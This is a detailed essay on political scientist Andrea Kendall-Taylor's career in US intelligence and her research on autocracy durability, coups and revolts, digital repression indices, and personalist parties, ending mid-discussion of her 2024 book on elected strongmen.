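# Andrea Kendall-Taylor: her career and her work on autocracy, digital repression and Russia

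## Education and government service, 2000 to 2018

Andrea Kendall-Taylor is an American political scientist who studies dictatorships, especially Russia's. She analysed Russia and its neighbours for US intelligence until 2018, and has since directed the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. People concerned with AI and political power read her mainly for her work on digital repression, the use of the internet, social media and AI to repress citizens and keep political control. She and her co-authors approach the common worry that AI could let a few people rule without much help from anyone else by asking first what already keeps dictators in office, and then what the new tools change.

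All of this work uses the terms "autocracy" and "regime". An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a political system whose citizens do not choose their leaders in free and fair elections. A regime is the group that holds power, together with its rules for choosing leaders. A regime can outlast a ruler who dies or steps down. In Azerbaijan, Ilham Aliyev succeeded his father, Heydar Aliyev, in 2003, and much the same group went on running the country.

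### From banking to the Caspian

The fullest public record of Kendall-Taylor's early career is the CV she filed with the House of Representatives in February 2019, available on the U.S. Congress website as *Andrea Kendall-Taylor*. She earned a politics degree with honours at Princeton, where she won a prize for thesis research in 2000. She then spent two years as a financial analyst in investment banking at Deutsche Bank before teaching English in Budapest in 2002–2003. The CV also lists a fellowship from the political science department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for the same year, so the exact start of her doctorate is a little unclear. By 2003 she was teaching at UCLA, and in 2005 she won a grant to study Russian.

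A fellowship in 2007 paid for a project with a community organisation in Kenya, but she did her main fieldwork in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan in 2007 and 2008, on Fulbright and Boren grants. Both countries are autocracies on the Caspian Sea that depend largely on oil. She researched oil and autocracy there for her dissertation, according to a biography that the U.S. House of Representatives published in 2022. In 2011 she published three articles on how rulers manage oil money.

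The Boren grant may have influenced Kendall-Taylor's move to the CIA, where she was working by 2009. It comes from a Pentagon programme that trains people in languages and regions important to national security. Award holders owe a period of service in return, which the programme's office, the DLNSEO, covers in its report, and they normally fulfil it in a federal job. It is unclear whether this obligation led her to the CIA or she was already heading there.

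### Three types of autocracy

UCLA was a good place to study dictatorship because Barbara Geddes, a political scientist there, had developed a way of classifying autocracies. Her typology is based on who, if anyone, can constrain a country's leader in practice, rather than on its constitution. *Barbara Geddes*, a profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the typology as the basis for a data project on authoritarian regimes since 1946.

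In a party-based autocracy the answer is the party. Its senior members have a real say over policy and appointments, and a leader who loses their support can lose the job, as Nikita Khrushchev did in the Soviet Union in 1964. In a military autocracy the answer is the officer corps. Argentina's generals went through several presidents between 1976 and 1983, and the armed forces stayed in charge throughout. In a personalist dictatorship nobody can say no. There may well be a ruling party and an army, but neither can act against the leader. (Monarchies, such as Saudi Arabia's, go into a category of their own.)

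Erica Frantz, a political scientist who has written with Kendall-Taylor for more than a decade, gave Vladimir Putin's Russia as the standard example of a personalist autocracy in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026). To judge how personalist an autocracy is, she and her co-authors look at the leader's relationships with the party and the security forces. Signs of personalism include regular purges of the inner circle and a presidential guard or youth militia that can counterbalance the regular army.

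These signs vary by degree, so they are hard to fit into a scheme with three categories. Frantz pointed to China, where power has become more personal under Xi Jinping. The same Communist Party regime has ruled there since 1949, so a single label for the whole period would miss this change. The change matters because personalist rule, according to Frantz, is linked to misguided foreign policy, corruption and harsher repression. She attributes much of the bad foreign policy to leaders who hear only from yes-men.

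Geddes later wrote *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) with Frantz and Joseph Wright, according to the UCLA Latin American Institute's *Barbara Geddes*. Kendall-Taylor was not a co-author, and her CV lists no doctoral supervisor, so her overlap with Geddes at UCLA only suggests a connection.

How Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright came to work together is only partly on record. Frantz told Democracy Paradox that she and Wright had worked on Latin America as graduate students, while Kendall-Taylor had worked on "Europe or Eastern Europe". Kendall-Taylor's fieldwork was actually further east, in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Each side had watched elected leaders in its own region concentrate power in their own hands, and around 2016 the three began a book about it. The publication list in Kendall-Taylor's CV fits this account, with Frantz first appearing as a co-author in 2014 and Wright in September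 2016. When the book came out, Frantz was at Michigan State University and Wright at Pennsylvania State University, according to CNAS's launch page, *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024).

### The CIA and the National Intelligence Council

Kendall-Taylor worked at the CIA from 2009 to 2015. The public record of her time there consists only of her title, senior political analyst in the Office of Russian and European Analysis, and one line in her official biographies, which lists her subjects as Russia and Eurasia, the political dynamics of autocracies, and democratic decline.

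The best available account of such a job comes from Brenda Seaver, a CIA analyst with a similar background, including a doctorate in political science. In *Alumni Confidential* (2021), an interview with IGCC, a University of California research institute, she said that analysts may write long assessments, contribute to papers that give the joint view of all the intelligence agencies, or help with operations. Seaver had published in academic journals and found peer review "a cakewalk" compared with the CIA's own editing. Before finalizing the president's daily intelligence briefing, its editors used to phone in the small hours with questions about an article.

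In 2015 Kendall-Taylor moved to the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which produces assessments agreed across the US intelligence agencies. In SpyCast's *The National Intelligence Council with Michael Collins* (2024), Collins, then the council's acting chair, explained that the CIA housed it from its founding in 1979, as a small group with enough distance from daily events to write longer-range estimates. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to make the agencies work together, and the NIC moved under the new director.

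At the time of the interview, the council had 18 national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region, such as Russia and Eurasia, or a subject, such as technology. Each officer is the lead analyst on that topic for the White House and speaks for all the agencies in Congress. Officers have only three to five deputies each, and Collins said they should not try to write everything with that small staff. They also draw on analysts in every agency, academics and companies. Some of this may have been different when Kendall-Taylor was there, since Collins also said the council had never before been so central to day-to-day policy.

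In her CV on the U.S. Congress site, Kendall-Taylor wrote that as deputy she supported the national intelligence officer's efforts to lead and coordinate the agencies' analysis of Russia and Eurasia. She also described preparing, coordinating and publishing assessments for senior policymakers, and maintaining a network of analysts, outside experts and the managers who direct intelligence gathering. Later biographies describe a larger role. According to the one on the U.S. House of Representatives site and CNAS's *Andrea Kendall-Taylor*, she "led" the intelligence community's strategic analysis on Russia, represented the agencies at policy meetings and briefed the Director of National Intelligence.

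The two versions can probably both be true of particular weeks or papers. But the CV's wording is safer, because Collins describes the national intelligence officer as the person who leads, and Kendall-Taylor worked under at least two of them. Julia Gurganus held the Russia and Eurasia post in December 2016. Christopher Bort held it from 2017 to 2021, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Christopher Bort*.

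The biographies also differ on how long she served. CNAS and the House say she spent eight years as a senior intelligence officer, while the consultancy WestExec, in *Andrea Kendall-Taylor*, says nine. Her CV lists her government service as 2009 to 2018 without giving months, so either figure fits.

### How the agencies agree on an assessment

A joint assessment usually starts with a question from a policymaker, though national intelligence officers also propose topics. The NIC decides who will draft it. The drafter need not work at the council, and Collins had written for it while working at the CIA. The draft then goes to the other agencies, whose analysts meet and argue over it line by line. If they cannot agree, the paper includes the dissent. Collins told SpyCast that he pressed his officers to look for disagreement, because a text that everyone can accept may have no substance.

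Each main judgement also carries a confidence level. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means plausible, credibly sourced information without enough corroboration. The heads of the agencies sign off at the end on the most formal product, the National Intelligence Estimate. The process can take months.

The best-known assessment from Kendall-Taylor's years at the National Intelligence Council concerned Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election. On December 6, 2016, President Obama asked for everything the intelligence agencies knew about the interference. A public version of the assessment came out a month later as the council's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017). According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election*, the CIA, the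 FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had high confidence that Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton. They also judged that the Russian government had "aspired" to help Donald Trump, though the NSA had only moderate confidence in that judgment.

CIA analysts drafted most of the assessment, although it was published under the NIC's name. PBS, in *Ex-CIA analyst challenges Trump's attempt to discredit Russian election interference probe*, described one of them, Michael Van Landingham, as a lead author. According to the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), the main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Agency heads excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's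 intelligence bureau. The NIC, which would normally have run the process, first saw the final draft a few hours before publication. The national intelligence officer for Russia told the reviewers that more time would have allowed a proper look at alternative explanations.

Two reviews suggest that the rush did less damage than one might expect. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, found no significant problems with the analysis and thought the split over confidence levels was justified. The CIA reviewers were more critical, concluding that the "aspired" judgement relied too heavily on a single report to deserve the high confidence that the CIA and FBI gave it. They also objected to a reference in the main text to the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, whereas the Senate committee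 had found that the dossier supported none of the judgements. The CIA reviewers still called the assessment as a whole defensible, a conclusion that is more persuasive because they worked for a director whom Trump had appointed.

Little is known about Kendall-Taylor's part in the assessment, and she does not appear to have described it in public. The Senate Intelligence Committee established that the Director of National Intelligence sent the request to her superior, Gurganus, and to the council's officer for cyber issues. Her title of deputy officer for Russia is weak evidence of a large role, because another deputy reported a limited one. In a statement declassified by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), a former deputy officer for cyber recalled having led the agencies' joint paper on cyber threats to the same election only months earlier. The team on the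 new assessment nonetheless gave this person one narrow topic and never showed them the most secret version in full, though they did help to write the less secret versions. This is the account of one person with a grievance, who also alleged pressure to endorse the judgement about Trump, whereas the analysts whom the Senate committee interviewed consistently denied any political pressure.

The rest of her government work also remains classified, so outsiders cannot tell which assessments she wrote, what she predicted about Russia, how often she was right or whether any official acted on her assessments. This makes it harder to judge how far to trust her forecasts, because forecasting was her job in these years.

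Her public work is easier to follow, and she did a surprising amount of it for a serving intelligence officer. All ten journal articles on her CV date from 2011 to 2017. One of her essays with Frantz, on populism as a route to autocracy, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* on December 5, 2016, the day before Obama ordered the election assessment. From 2016 she was also a non-resident associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Each spring from 2015 to 2017 she taught a graduate course at a university in or near the capital. She taught global governance at George Mason in 2015 and American University in 2016, and the rise of autocracy at Georgetown in 2017.

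## Research on how dictatorships last and fall, 2010 to 2018

Nearly all the research Kendall-Taylor published during her government years is about how dictators stay in office and what removes them. It is much easier to check than her intelligence work because it uses data that other scholars can examine.

### Saving or spending oil money

Her first articles came from her fieldwork on the Caspian. A sudden rise in oil income can hurt a country by pushing up wages and the exchange rate until its farms and factories cannot compete with imports, a problem economists call Dutch disease. The usual advice is to save much of the money abroad and bring it home slowly, as good projects become available. Kazakhstan limited its spending and saved more of its oil earnings abroad than Azerbaijan, which sharply raised spending at home.

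In *Political Insecurity and Oil*, Kendall-Taylor attributed the difference to how long each president could expect to stay in power. A ruler who feels safe can save now and spend later, but one who fears losing office soon needs the money to keep supporters loyal and has little reason to leave savings to a successor. Both presidents looked fairly secure, but she judged that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan could expect to stay in power longer than Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan.

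Two countries are too few to settle the point, so she also compared autocracies that had gone through oil booms. She measured how much of the extra revenue each government saved abroad, using the three years before the boom as a baseline. Because nobody can observe a ruler's private expectations, she used a statistical estimate of the regime's risk of falling, based on conditions such as income, growth and civil war. Governments at lower estimated risk saved a larger share of the extra revenue.

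The causation may also run the other way, with savings making a ruler safer. *Oil price volatility and political unrest* (2020) argues that whether low oil prices bring protests depends on a government's foreign reserves. Expected tenure is also hard to judge from outside. Nazarbayev gave up the presidency in 2019 and lost his remaining power in January 2022, while Aliyev stayed in power. These outcomes do not refute a claim about what the two men expected a decade earlier, but they show the risk of inferring those expectations from how stable their countries looked.

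Another article, *Purchasing Power*, examined how spending around elections helped the same two regimes survive. (Kendall-Taylor's CV dates it to 2011, though the volume number suggests 2012.) Even a ruler who cannot lose an election may want a convincing win, and raising wages or pensions before the vote can help secure one. But both regimes survived, so comparing them cannot show whether either would have fallen without the spending.

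### A record of fallen regimes

From 2014 Kendall-Taylor wrote mostly with Frantz. Their articles cover autocracies worldwide and rely heavily on the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which Geddes, Wright and Frantz published in 2014. It records when each autocracy since 1946 began and ended, what type it was and how it fell. In her CV, Frantz (2022) lists the article presenting the data set among the ten most cited ever in the journal *Perspectives on Politics*.

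The data set separates the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. When a regime falls, a new dictatorship may take over, as in Iran in 1979, or democracy may follow, as in Tunisia in 2011. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz used separate data from the political scientist Milan Svolik, which they extended, to study how individual leaders lost office.

Both sources depend on judgement. The coders record whoever really holds power, so they count Putin as Russia's leader even in 2008–2012, when Dmitry Medvedev was president (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, *After Putin*, 2022).

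### Parties, legislatures and torture

In *A dictator's toolkit*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) studied how cooptation relates to repression in dictatorships. Cooptation means keeping potential opponents loyal by giving them benefits or a place in parties and legislatures. They found that dictators who relied on it censored less but used more torture and political imprisonment.

Their explanation is that once opponents are coopted into a legislature, the regime knows who they are, can watch them and can gauge their support. It then has less need for broad censorship, which annoys everyone. But a rival can also use an official position to build a following and try to take over, so the dictator has more reason to jail or torture particular people. The same idea matters for Kendall-Taylor's later work on digital repression, since surveillance is another way for a regime to identify its opponents.

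The statistics cannot fully establish that cooptation causes the torture, because dictators choose whether to have a legislature. A dictator who faces dangerous rivals might win some over with seats and imprison others, in which case the threat from rivals would explain both the cooptation and the repression.

### Elections and long-lived regimes

In *Mimicking Democracy to Prolong Autocracies* (2014), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz examined whether parties, legislatures and elections help autocracies last. They summarised their results, which cover 1946 to 2012, on the political science site Good Authority in 2015. During the Cold War, autocracies with multiple parties and a legislature lasted 11 years on average, compared with five years for those without them. After the Cold War, the averages were 19 and five years. Autocracies that also held regular elections lasted slightly longer, averaging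 22 years after the Cold War.

Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues explain this partly by the fact that elections can attract foreign aid and make a regime look legitimate at home. Parties and legislatures also let citizens take part in politics on the regime's terms, with less risk of unrest than brute force. They say these institutions can also backfire, as in Sri Lanka, where President Mahinda Rajapaksa lost an election in January 2015.

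The gap between 19 years and five probably overstates the benefit. A regime that falls in its second year may not have had time to set up a legislature, and it then counts as a short-lived regime without one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also described such institutions as "almost universal" by then, so the five-year average must come from a small and probably unusual set of regimes.

### When a dictator dies

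Eleven of the world's 55 dictators were 69 or older in 2016. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) expected these leaders' deaths to bring neither the reform nor the chaos that many observers predicted. (Kendall-Taylor's CV lists the article as "In the Wake of Dictators".) They looked at all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. According to their summary in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the regime was still in place the following year in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

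So about ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the following year, and democracy followed in about three of those countries (30 percent). The paper argues that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind an elite that had chosen not to overthrow him, and that the simplest way for its members to keep their privileges is to agree on a successor. This is harder in highly personalised dictatorships, which have no strong party or army to manage the handover, and 22 percent of them collapsed, compared with 6 percent of the others.

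Comparing death in office with other exits makes it look safer for the regime, because many coups and revolts are attempts to end the regime. An ordinary year would be a fairer benchmark. If regimes last 12 to 20 years on average, as in Kendall-Taylor's work on elections, then very roughly 5 to 8 percent fall in any given year. The 13 percent that fall by the year after a ruler's death is somewhat above that rate, while the 24 percent that fall within five years is about normal. A ruler's death may therefore be a slightly risky moment, but the main conclusion still holds that it rarely brings down the regime and very rarely brings democracy.

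The authors said Zimbabwe was at elevated risk if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. A year later the army removed him, and his party stayed in power.

### From coups to revolts

In the 1960s and 1970s, about half of the autocrats who lost power were ousted in coups. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014) argued in *How Autocracies Fall* that mass revolt was becoming the greater danger. In *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (2014), they reported that revolts accounted for 4 percent of autocrats' exits during the Cold War, 12 percent after it, and a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Coups had fallen to less than 10 percent of exits in the last decade of the data.

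*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, gave several reasons for the shift from coups to revolts. Military regimes, where a coup is the normal way to change leaders, had shrunk from 38 percent of autocracies to less than 10 percent. Western governments had begun to suspend aid after coups. Social media made protests easier to organise, although dictators could also use it to track opponents. The shift seemed hopeful for democracy, which had followed 45 percent of revolts but only 10 percent of coups.

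The recent surge is weak evidence of a trend. The Arab uprisings removed four rulers in little more than a year, and so few rulers left office in the three-year window that those four were enough to raise the share sharply.

Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors later counted regimes instead of leaders. Coups ended about a third of the 198 autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, but about 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that ended through protest rose from 16 to 23 percent. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright called mass mobilisation the most frequent and destabilising threat to contemporary dictatorships.

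The later period has few cases, so chance could explain some of the change. If 35 regimes fell in that period, a total that would fit both percentages, then coups ended three of them and protests eight. At the earlier rates, coups would have ended about twelve and protests about six. A drop from twelve coups to three is very unlikely to be chance, but two extra successful protest movements easily could be.

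Using shares is also a problem because, when coups become rarer, every other cause of collapse makes up more of the total, even if it is no more common than before. Among regimes that fell by means other than a coup, protest ended nearly the same share in both periods, about 24 percent in the earlier one and about 25 percent in the later one. The figures for individual leaders leave more room for a real increase, but a larger share of exits does not mean that a dictator's risk of facing a successful revolt in any given year has gone up, especially as regimes have been lasting longer.

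Coups and revolts are also hard to tell apart. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a removal by soldiers or other insiders as a coup only if there was no large-scale mobilisation. But they also note that security forces often decide whether a protest succeeds, by refusing to protect the leader or by stepping in themselves, as Egypt's generals did with Hosni Mubarak in 2011. These figures therefore don't mean that dictators can stop worrying about the army.

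There is therefore strong evidence for the decline of coups up to 2017, but much weaker evidence for the rise of revolts. The decline may not have lasted, since a run of African coups began in 2020, after the figures end. One of them, in Gabon in 2023, ended the Bongo family's 56-year rule.

### Publishing from inside the government

Readers could usually tell that Kendall-Taylor worked for the government, though the wording varied. Both 2014 essays on revolts describe her as "a member of the U.S. intelligence community", and the listing for *A dictator's toolkit* gives a similar affiliation. The author note for a textbook she wrote with Frantz and Natasha Ezrow, reproduced in Porchlight Books' *About Andrea Kendall-Taylor*, describes her as "an Analyst for the United States Government". The 2015 essay for Good Authority mentions her doctorate but no employer. By 2016 she was using her National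 Intelligence Council title, both in the essay on dictators' deaths and in the contributor notes to an article she wrote with Frantz on how personalist dictatorships democratise.

None of the four online essays has the usual disclaimer that the views are the author's own, not the government's. The CIA normally reviews such writing by its officers before publication, so the missing disclaimer does not mean that she published without permission.

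### One-man rule

In 2016 Wright joined the pair to write "The New Dictators", an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the spread of personalist dictatorship. Its main statistic is that personalist regimes rose from 23 percent of all dictatorships in 1988 to 40 percent, which Kendall-Taylor (2019) repeated in testimony to Congress. Frantz has since given a partial explanation on Democracy Paradox. She said that during the Cold War the Soviet Union invested in communist parties abroad and the United States trained Latin American officers, which strengthened institutions that could restrain a leader. Much of that support ended with the Cold War.

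The number of personalist regimes rose less than the percentages suggest, because the total number of autocracies was shrinking. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted 73 autocracies in 1991 and 57 in 2012, so the two percentages imply an increase from roughly 17 personalist regimes to 23. Much of the rise in the share must therefore come from the disappearance of other kinds of dictatorship. The count also misses gradual shifts like the one under Xi Jinping. When China abolished presidential term limits in March 2018, the three authors wrote in a headline that Xi had "not quite" become the country's strongman.

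*The global rise of personalized politics* (2017) extended the argument to democracies. Its examples, according to JWorldTimes' *The Global Rise of Personalized Politics*, included Hungary, Poland, Turkey and the Philippines, and potentially the United States. The earlier essay had suggested why voters might accept personalized politics. In a passage quoted in Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, it cited research finding that people who fear social change or outside threats become more willing to support a strong leader who will use force to keep order.

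The claim about democracies was more tentative than the one about dictatorships. Frantz described the trio's 2024 book as their "first foray into democratic systems", though it came out seven years after this article. Scholars have also been slow to take up the idea. The host of Democracy Paradox remarked in 2026 that they rarely discuss personalism in democracies and mostly study populism instead, although many of the leaders they have in mind are the same.

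## Digital repression and elected strongmen, 2018 to 2026

After leaving government in 2018, Kendall-Taylor was free to recommend policy, and Congress soon asked her to. On February 26, 2019, she testified before the House Intelligence Committee with former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, former NATO Secretary General Anders Fogh Rasmussen and the exiled Chinese lawyer Teng Biao. It was the committee's first open hearing of the new Congress, according to the transcript, *National Security Implications of the Rise of Authoritarianism* (2019).

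In her written statement, Kendall-Taylor (2019) said that dictators had learned to use social media to tighten their control, and that facial recognition and AI would "intensify and accelerate" this. She wrote nothing more about AI as a tool of repression, and gave slightly more space to its effect on jobs. If AI displaced workers and governments failed to train them for new work, she expected the forces behind populism to keep growing.

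Most of the statement described how democracies and dictatorships were changing. Coups had ended 64 percent of the democracies that collapsed between 1946 and 1999. In the decade before the hearing, elected leaders who dismantled democracy from within accounted for 40 percent of collapses, about as many as coups. Democracies become safer after roughly 17 to 20 years, but mainly because coups become rarer, so age offers little protection against such leaders. Gradual decline gives opponents no single moment to rally around, so she urged Congress to agree in advance on warning signs and responses.

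By Kendall-Taylor's figures, the average lifespan of an autocracy had risen 43 percent since the Cold War, from 14 years to 20, though she said it had "nearly doubled".

### The Digital Dictators

A year later, she made a much fuller argument about AI with Frantz and Wright in "The Digital Dictators" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). They began with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, at least half a million informants in a country of about 16 million people. Few dictators could build anything like it. The article cited one security agent or informant for every 5,090 citizens in Saddam Hussein's Iraq and one for every 10,000 in Chad under Hissène Habré.

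AI lets a regime watch more people with fewer employees, because software can read messages, scan social media and track people's movements. Citizens who assume the regime is watching also start to censor themselves, so the regime has less need for force. A regime doesn't have to develop the tools itself. The Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes, and Israeli, Italian and American firms had sold to autocracies too.

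A leader can also use these tools to monitor his own officials. China's censors often leave complaints about local corruption on the social media site Weibo because the posts show Beijing how local officials are performing. Insiders have always been a danger to dictators, so the ability to monitor them is relevant to the worry that AI could let a few people rule without much help. But a regime still needs people to make arrests, even if it needs fewer for surveillance, and Kendall-Taylor's work on revolts showed that a ruler can fall when the security forces refuse to act.

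Many of the article's policy proposals concerned suppliers of surveillance technology. Drawing on a CNAS report from December 2019, the authors wanted Congress to restrict exports of hardware that uses AI to identify people by face, voice or gait. They also called for more sanctions on companies that equip abusive regimes, and suggested banning American investment in firms such as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. They proposed using the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the US Treasury punish individual foreigners for human rights abuses, to sanction Chinese officials responsible for the mass detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang.

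They recommended supporting laws on surveillance and watchdog groups in fragile democracies, because a government can buy cameras to fight crime and later use them against the opposition. They also wanted the United States to lead in AI and to agree with other democracies on standards for digital surveillance.

In December 2021, the Treasury barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares. However, American rules can do little to stop a Chinese supplier from selling to an African government, so such controls probably make surveillance technology more expensive for dictators without cutting off the supply.

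Kendall-Taylor's view of who would benefit most from technology depended on the time frame. In 2020, she co-wrote an essay for War on the Rocks which said that autocracies "seem to be outpacing free societies" in using technology for political ends. In *Foreign Affairs* that same month, she and her co-authors expected citizens and governments to keep overtaking each other in the near term, and open societies to adapt better in the long run. They based the long-run forecast on a general appeal to history, much weaker support than they had for their claims about the present.

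### Measuring digital repression

The statistics behind the article come from *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, which the three published in March 2020 through V-Dem, a project that uses the judgements of country experts to score countries' political systems. The paper combines six of these scores into an index. The six scores measure how far a government censors social media, monitors it and shuts it down, how often it shuts down the internet or filters political websites, and how widely people use social media that the government controls.

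To check whether the six scores belong together, the authors calculated Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, it equals kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Alpha was 0.943, which implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between any two items. Regimes that score high on one item tend to score high on the others, so combining the scores into a single index is reasonable. The index could still be wrong, because an expert who thinks of a regime as harsh may give it high scores on every item.

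There is some reason to worry about this, because the index has correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with outside data on internet shutdowns and political filtering. The authors attribute this to shutdown records often counting local events, such as those in Kashmir, while V-Dem's experts rate the whole country. That may explain the low correlation with the shutdown data, but the correlation with the filtering data is the lowest. The outside sources also agree poorly with each other, so V-Dem's ratings are not necessarily wrong.

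A bigger problem for the argument about AI is that no item in the index measures AI separately. A government can monitor social media with AI or with human staff, and it can shut down the internet without either. Facial recognition cameras in the street don't count, because every question is about the internet or social media. The analysis also stops in 2017, well before language models could read and summarise private messages in bulk. The paper therefore provides evidence about online censorship and surveillance in general, but little about what AI adds.

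A government may refrain from digital repression only because it lacks the means, so the authors built a second index to measure digital capacity. It combines scores for cyber security, the ability to shut down the internet, the ability to filter it, and the staff and resources to regulate online content. Its reliability is 0.818, lower than that of the first index. Dictatorships used more digital repression than their capacity would suggest, and democracies used less. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, scored high on repression despite limited capacity, since crude methods such as shutdowns need little skill.

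### Protest and violence

For their main tests on protest, Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, because countries such as China and Mozambique differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to reveal much about censorship. They used the previous year's digital repression to predict protest, since a revolt can change a country's repression score for the year in which it happens. After protesters toppled Tunisia's ruler in 2011, for instance, experts sharply lowered the country's score for that year. They also adjusted for digital capacity, population, the leader's time in office, the time since the last protest and how much domestic online media people consumed.

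A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than one standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points from a baseline of 58 percent. Even after a large increase in digital repression, a regime was still more likely than not to face a protest. The rise also reduced the amount of protest by roughly 6 to 10 percent. The effect on whether protests occurred weakened over the period while the effect on their amount grew, which might mean that regimes were getting worse at preventing protests but better at keeping them small.

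The authors' main example is Cambodia, where the government blocked Facebook for a time and set up a "Cyber War Team" after protests over the 2013 election. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used brute force against the protesters, so we can't tell from this case how much the digital measures contributed.

Digital repression could plausibly make a regime either less violent or more so. If surveillance stops opposition from forming, there are fewer protests to crush. If it identifies the most dangerous opponents, the regime can jail or torture them with less risk of the backlash that follows indiscriminate violence. To see which effect was stronger, the authors compared yearly changes in the index with yearly changes in torture and political killing.

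Digital repression and state violence rose together, even when the authors left out civil wars and years in which a regime collapsed. Both sets of scores come from V-Dem's experts, whose general impressions of a country could explain some of the link, though the authors also checked it using a measure of violence from another source. They cite Egypt, where the government hacked dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

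This seems to conflict with the suggestion in *Foreign Affairs* that self-censorship lets a regime do without physical force. Both can be true if most people fall silent and the regime then concentrates on the few who don't. Even so, the finding suggests that dictators with digital tools still depended on police and jailers.

The tool a regime uses may also matter. Frantz and colleagues cite research on Syria by the political scientist Anita Gohdes, who found that violence was more targeted where the government could monitor people online than where it could not. A shutdown silences protesters but also prevents the regime from reading their messages. An index that counts both shutdowns and monitoring therefore combines tools that may have opposite effects on how targeted violence is.

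### Do digital tools keep dictators in power?

The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Comparing regimes with one another, Frantz and colleagues found that those with one more unit of digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, a drop of roughly a third from the baseline of about 3.7 percent. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and again not significant. They wrote that they could not establish that digital repression causes regimes to last longer.

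Kendall-Taylor and colleagues were much more confident in *Foreign Affairs*, where they wrote that digital autocracies had become "far more durable" than both earlier dictatorships and their less technologically skilled peers. They noted that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017 and that the survivors had higher average levels of digital repression. That comparison doesn't control for wealth, regime type or any other factor that helps dictators last.

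They also reported that before 2000 the typical dictatorship had ruled for about ten years, compared with nearly 25 years since. Digital tools can explain at most part of that increase, because a regime that had lasted 25 years by 2017 came to power by 1992 and had already survived for years before most governments had significant digital tools.

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor made the claim more strongly still in a chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), writing that their research shows digital repression "is making authoritarian regimes more durable". They cited the V-Dem paper, which does not show this. They were more careful about AI. They cited the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that 80 percent of the fifty countries with the highest military spending use AI-based surveillance, but added that this doesn't mean these countries use it for repression.

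Some analysts think digital control may weaken dictatorships. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* cites the *Foreign Affairs* article as an example of the view it disputes. The alliance argues that dictators adopt these tools mainly out of insecurity, and that relying on them creates risks that will become the regimes' "Achilles' Heel". Self-censorship could be one such risk, because people who expect the regime to read their messages stop writing what they think. Frantz and colleagues instead expect digital tools to give dictators a better picture of public opinion.

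An insecure ruler may still use surveillance effectively, so the motive doesn't settle the dispute, but it does make the statistics harder to interpret. If regimes step up digital repression when they are in danger, that danger could hide a real benefit and produce the near-zero result. Comparisons across regimes could instead overstate the benefit, since a well-organised state is likely to be good at both surveillance and survival.

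Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) make a different complaint in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*. They think research on digital dictatorship, including both of the 2020 publications, lacks a theory that connects the tools to a dictator's aims. They would start with three aims every dictator has: to know what people are planning, to influence how they behave and to shape what they believe. The criticism is a little harsh on the V-Dem paper, which tests two rival theories about violence. But their approach would help with the mixed index, because monitoring serves the first aim and shutdowns mostly serve the second.

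### Parties that belong to their leader

When Kendall-Taylor warned Congress about elected leaders in 2019, she was already working with Frantz and Wright on the book that became *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024). They wanted to explain why some elected leaders dismantle democracy while others try and fail, and they attribute the difference to the leader's own party. A personalist party exists mainly to further its leader's career, not to promote a policy programme. According to CNAS, they collected original data on how personalist the parties of democratically elected leaders were from 1991 to 2020.

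Frantz described some of the signs to Democracy Paradox. The clearest is that the leader founded the party. Others are that the leader funds it personally, controls who runs for office and has built few local branches. The authors score each party before its leader takes power, because a later score might reflect damage the leader has already done. They think measures of populism have this problem. The more Recep Tayyip Erdoğan harmed democracy in Turkey, for example, the more likely experts were to call him a populist.

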